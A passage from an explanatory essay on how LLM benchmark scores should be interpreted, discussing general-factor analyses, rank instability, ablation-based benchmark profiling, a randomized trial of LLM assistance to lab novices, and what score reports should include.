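Release date may be the equivalent of age for language models. In Zhu's data, it accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −5 to 33 percentage points. Removing the trend only shows how much information the benchmarks add beyond a model's release date. It doesn't give a purer measure of ability, because the trend also includes real progress.

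Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a similar argument about model size. The study used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a varied set that includes logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and model size explained almost half of the differences between models on that factor. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

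Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities. Three factors replaced the dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size.

The results don't support this explanation very well. The new analysis also put the scores on a different scale, which corrects for guessing and stretches out differences near the top. When Kearns changed only the scale and left size out, the three factors' shares barely changed, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the general factor. The number of abilities a factor analysis finds can depend on which scale is used for the scores.

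The new method also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an older method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

The general factor may also have weakened when developers began training models to reason before answering. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The first component, which is closely related to the general factor, explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that a second factor now separates "depth of search" from "breadth of recall", which seems similar to the distinction between prediction and retrieval.

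Four models are far too few to establish this. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variation on average. The label "breadth of recall" is also doubtful, because that group includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of coding problems. Zhu's much larger 2026 sample still has a dominant general factor, though it uses different benchmarks and mixes models of different ages.

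### Differences that an average hides

Smaller factors can matter even when the general factor dominates. When Zhu used three factors instead of one average to predict the economic benchmarks, the explained variation rose from 77% to 81%. The three factors did better than the average with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

An improvement of four points is small, but the average was also less precise than you would expect from 77%, with a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. An error that size hardly matters when we compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026, but it matters a lot to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month with almost the same overall score. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same period and reporting the benchmarks separately.

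Exact ranks are also less reliable than broad groups. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used six benchmarks to estimate the general ability of more than 4,000 open models, accounting for factors such as who submitted each model and how its developers had tuned it. About 90% of the models in the top 10% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 10% of the new ranking, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Some of this change could be noise in the new ranking. Similarly, ranking models on MMLU's STEM questions alone replaced 22% of the top 50, despite the 0.965 correlation between the two abilities.

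Hardy and colleagues also separated general ability from what was specific to each benchmark, then estimated how both changed with model size. The table shows the change associated with a tenfold increase in parameters, in units of the study's ability scale. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how stable each estimate was.

| Ability | Change with ten times the parameters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
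| General | +1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | +0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH (hardest level) | +0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA | +0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Hardy and colleagues treat MMLU-Pro as a knowledge test and GPQA and BBH as reasoning tests. They conclude that gains in knowledge depend heavily on model size, but that size does little for complex reasoning.

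The second half of that conclusion is too strong. Larger models score higher on GPQA and BBH because their general ability is higher. The table shows only that they improve more than their general ability would predict on MMLU-Pro, but not on GPQA or BBH. The labels are also questionable, since Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to require more reasoning than MMLU, and GPQA requires a lot of specialist knowledge.

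Still, the broad pattern agrees with the ratings by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, in which knowledge depended mostly on model size and reasoning improved with training to think. A larger model can therefore rise in an overall ranking partly because it knows more, even if its reasoning hasn't improved as much.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the same study, models that used a chat template, a sign of training to follow instructions, were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following benchmark and 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories. These are only associations, and the second is much less reliable than the first. But the average alone would show a small change where there may be a large gain and a large loss.

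### Do benchmarks test what their labels say?

Reporting knowledge and reasoning separately helps only if the benchmarks measure what they are labeled as measuring, a property called construct validity. Factor analysis can't establish this because it shows only which scores go together, and researchers still have to decide what a factor means. According to a review by Bean and colleagues that Zhu cites, only 53% of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity.

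Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out what benchmarks measure by disabling parts of a model. Their method has four steps:

1. They defined ten abilities, such as recalling stored knowledge and deductive reasoning, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. Ten volunteers checked a sample and picked the intended ability 92% of the time.
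2. For each ability, they estimated how much every weight in the model mattered. The estimate multiplies the weight by how strongly the model's error on those questions responds to a small change in it.
3. They set the most important 1% or so of the weights to zero, choosing only from the layers that process each token separately. Disabling weights throughout the model, including those that move information between tokens, made its output incoherent.
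4. They retested the model on ten benchmarks and measured how much of its advantage over guessing it had lost.

The result is the Ability Impact Score:

(original score − score after disabling) / (original score − chance score)

If a model falls from 80% to 69% on four-option questions, where chance is 25%, the impact is 11/55 = 0.20. An impact near 0 suggests that the benchmark hardly depends on the ability, and a negative impact means that the model did better without those weights.

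The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B, the main model tested.

| Benchmark | Stored knowledge | Deductive reasoning | Quantitative reasoning | Largest impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.091 | 0.075 | 0.060 | Stored knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −0.010 | 0.019 | −0.003 | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, both 0.033 |
| Natural Questions Open (facts) | 0.086 | 0.059 | 0.070 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |
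| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.047 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.266 | 0.047 | 0.227 | Understanding relationships, 0.328 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks require several abilities and that benchmarks with similar labels can require quite different ones. This is plausible, since solving a mathematics problem involves knowing what the words mean as well as doing the sums, and a retrieval score can partly reflect reasoning.

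The detailed profiles are harder to believe. It would be strange if a test that asks for facts depended more on spatial reasoning than on stored knowledge. More likely, the disabled weights serve many purposes, so disabling them does general damage. Disabling weights that matter equally for all ten abilities would give a baseline for this damage.

Some of the published figures also disagree with one another. On Natural Questions Open, disabling the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an impact of 0.33, but the published score is 0.09. Kim and colleagues report that disabling irrelevant abilities improved accuracy on LogiQA by one or two percentage points, but an impact of −0.010 implies a gain of less than one point. They tested only three models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the profiles might differ in larger ones.

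The ordinary scores in the study illustrate the danger of averaging more clearly. CommonsenseQA and Natural Questions Open both count as tests of knowledge:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | Natural Questions Open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.7% | 4.7% |

Llama has the higher average score if the two tests are weighted equally, but Qwen does if CommonsenseQA gets more than about 70% of the weight. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tests mainly to the abilities they require. Format must also explain part of it, because CommonsenseQA offers five options while the other test requires an exact answer. Even so, Llama's average of 47.5% does not describe its performance on either test.

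### From a knowledge score to a practical effect

Going from what a model knows to what people can do with its help requires a further inference. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which might suggest that they would make beginners much more successful in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomized trial.

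The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave them access to the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks between June and August 2025, without human guidance. The staff who assessed their results didn't know which group each person was in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759), but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

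The benchmark scores may still be correct despite this result, because the benchmarks measured how well models answer questions, while the trial measured how well beginners complete physical work with a model's help. Only a direct test of how well beginners do this work can support a claim about it, and newer models would need a new trial.

### What a score report needs

Suppose the developer of model B, which scored 68 on prediction, says that it predicts well. The number alone supports very little.

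The report should first give separate scores for retrieval and prediction, with the uncertainty of each. If models A and B each answered 200 questions of each kind, B's 18-point lead on prediction has a margin of error of about 9 points, and A's 10-point lead on retrieval has one of about 7, so both leads are probably real. Averaging the scores gives B a 4-point lead with a margin of about 6 points, which could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models.

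Each score also needs its chance level and, for multiple-choice questions, the score a model can get from the options alone.

Scores in difficulty bands show where a model's predictions stop being useful. B could score 68% overall by getting 85% on the easier half of the yes/no questions and 51% on the harder half, about as well as guessing. Retrieval questions need the same bands, which should be based on people's results, expert ratings or demand scales rather than on models' errors.

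A human baseline helps show whether the model is weak or the outcomes are unpredictable. If experts scored 53% on the harder half, we would learn little about B's reasoning from its 51%, but if they scored 80%, B would have missed something that people can infer. The experts should see the same information as the model and answer before the outcomes are known, preferably on questions in their own field.

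Calibration matters whenever someone acts on the model's probabilities. If B is right 68% of the time and always states 68% confidence in its answer, its average Brier score is 0.218. If it always states 95% confidence, the score is 0.291, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the 95% figure would mislead anyone who relied on it. The report should also give the share of events that happened, because Brier scores depend on it.

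Finally, a report should give the dates of the test, the questions and their outcomes, and the model's measured knowledge cutoff. It should score events before and after that cutoff separately, and do the same for forecasts made with and without search. Otherwise, in a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, GPT-5's 83% and 39% on the economic facts described earlier would average to 61% and hide the weaker result.
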